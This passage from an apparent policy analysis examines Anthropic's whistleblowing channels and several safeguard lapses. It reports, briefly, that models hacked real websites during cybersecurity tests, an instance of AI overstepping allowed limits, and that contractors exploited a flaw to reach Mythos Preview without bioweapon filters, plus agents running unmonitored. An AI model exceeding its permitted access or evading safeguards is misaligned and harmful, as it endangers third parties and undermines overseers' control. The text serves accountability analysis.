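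Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the danger in practice, partly because most conversations were short.

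This is fairly reassuring, but the check was least thorough where Anthropic's account suggests an attacker could have hidden. Someone who took a red-teaming job to get dangerous answers would have produced transcripts that looked like red-teaming. Staff read 30 of the roughly 378 flagged transcripts in that group, or about 8%. The search also relied on one model to find the harmful messages.

Anthropic corrected its February assessment of the risk because it had not considered the feedback platforms. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, called the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade" and placed it in the category of known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

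The Next Web does not report how Anthropic discovered the gap. An engineer may have noticed the setting, or someone may have filed a report. Anthropic may also have found it while investigating the API-key incident, which involved the same platforms and which it learned of in the same month. The article does not favor any of these explanations.

The article also does not say that Anthropic treated the gap as a breach of the policy. There is a strong argument that it was one, because Anthropic had activated the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, and for most of the period version 2.2 required those protections to withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Giving 50,000 poorly screened people access without filters is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Anthropic might answer that contractors who help train a model don't count as users it deploys the model to, or that the standard applied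 to its safeguards overall. Neither defence is obviously right, and Anthropic is not known to have offered either.

### The API key and the outside tip

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic alerted the company to a separate problem. According to The Next Web, some contractors working for data-labelling firms had used a security flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters against biological weapons.

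Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take any model weights or reach customers' data. The article does not say whether Anthropic considered this a breach of its policy either. Anthropic had promised safeguards but had not promised that nobody would get past them, so the contractors' misconduct alone doesn't show that the company broke a commitment. The missing filters on Mythos Preview are harder to excuse, for the same reasons as the larger gap.

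This is the clearest case in which a warning led to a quick and visible result, but the warning came from an outsider, and no account connects it to the noncompliance channel. It is also unclear how many contractors could have used that channel. AIWI thought the December 2025 rules might cover two groups of outsiders, research partners and organisations that evaluate models. Contractors at labelling vendors belong to neither group, though they were well placed to notice that a model was answering questions it should have refused.

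### Did anyone warn Anthropic about its cybersecurity tests?

On August 10, 2026, US Representative Greg Casar demanded information from Anthropic after it disclosed that its models had hacked real websites during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic replied two weeks later.

In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered. They included whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of this danger, which models and dates its review had covered, and whether it could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

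The question matters because no other public account addresses whether someone inside Anthropic raised a problem and the company failed to act on it. Asking it does not imply that an employee gave such a warning. Anthropic's incomplete answer neither confirms nor clearly denies that a warning was ignored. Confirmation would be strong evidence that reports do not work, and a clear denial would remove one reason to suspect that they don't.

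Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced models as agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Because the incidents had taken place in other organisations' computing environments, the company also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. As far as is known, trouble at another company prompted the review that led to these substantial corrections.

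### What the lack of published reports shows

There is no known public record of how many noncompliance reports Anthropic has received or what came of any of them. Anthropic's policy page, which logs changes up to May 26, 2026, contains neither. In March, Anthropic announced there that it had widened the reporting channels, but did not say whether anyone had used the old ones. A Risk Report or system card could still contain a figure that no one has commented on, since these documents are long, with the August report alone running to 186 pages.

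This silence is weak evidence about whether the channel works. Anthropic gives the Board its figures in private and can choose whether to announce even a confirmed breach. Suppose, for illustration, that three employee reports had each led Anthropic to fix a problem, and that each had an independent 10% chance of appearing in a public document. There would still be a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) that none of them appeared.

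Anthropic disclosed so many embarrassing problems in the August report that it might also be expected to mention an employee who had caught one, which makes its silence slightly more informative. Besides the missing filters, thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run in which Anthropic directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. He thought the company had disclosed a good deal that it did not have to.

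But Anthropic has reasons to keep that detail private even if it discloses the mistake itself. If only two or three people could have known about a faulty setting, saying that an employee had raised it would nearly identify the person. Staff might also raise a problem on Slack and fix it the same afternoon without anyone filing a formal report. The company could then accurately say in a public document that it had found the problem itself.

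### What a visible effect would look like

If an employee had reported the missing filters in September 2025, Anthropic could have made the report's effect visible by saying that it found the gap through a staff report and when it turned the filters on. It could have done this without naming anyone, as it did when it disclosed that an outside tip had exposed the misuse of the API key. If it worried about identifying the employee, it could have waited and combined several cases.

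Annual figures would give less detail about any one case but would show more about the reporting channel as a whole. The most useful would be the number of reports that Anthropic confirmed and the share of those that led it to change a safeguard, delay a model or correct a document. It would also help to know how often Anthropic responded to a confirmed breach by relaxing the rule. Without that figure, readers couldn't tell how many resolved reports were like the late tests of 2024, where part of the remedy was a longer deadline.

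Anthropic has already revised one report after outside criticism. *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its analysis of Mythos Preview, included a passage that a critic read as claiming there was an achievable path to keeping risk low as AI became much more powerful. The critic doubted that Anthropic's own employees believed this, and cited Karnofsky's public statements. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf explained that the sentence was meant to cover only the specific alignment failures found in Mythos Preview. According to the changelog, Anthropic revised two sections on April 10, three days after publication, to make that clear. The changelog does not mention the critic, but the complaint, the reply and the correction are all public, so readers can compare them.

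In the same correction, Anthropic made a more substantive change, clarifying that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. An employee who had worked on those tests could easily have spotted the error, but so could a careful reader who asked for details, and the changelog does not record who spotted it.

METR's review of the February Risk Report also left a record of its influence. METR published its assessment of the report as it first received it, along with an updated assessment that anticipated changes to the text. It said it expected the public version to change accordingly, and promised another review if the changes differed in ways that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore compare METR's criticism with Anthropic's response. They can't do this for an employee's report, because the complaint, the investigation and the response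 can all stay inside the company.
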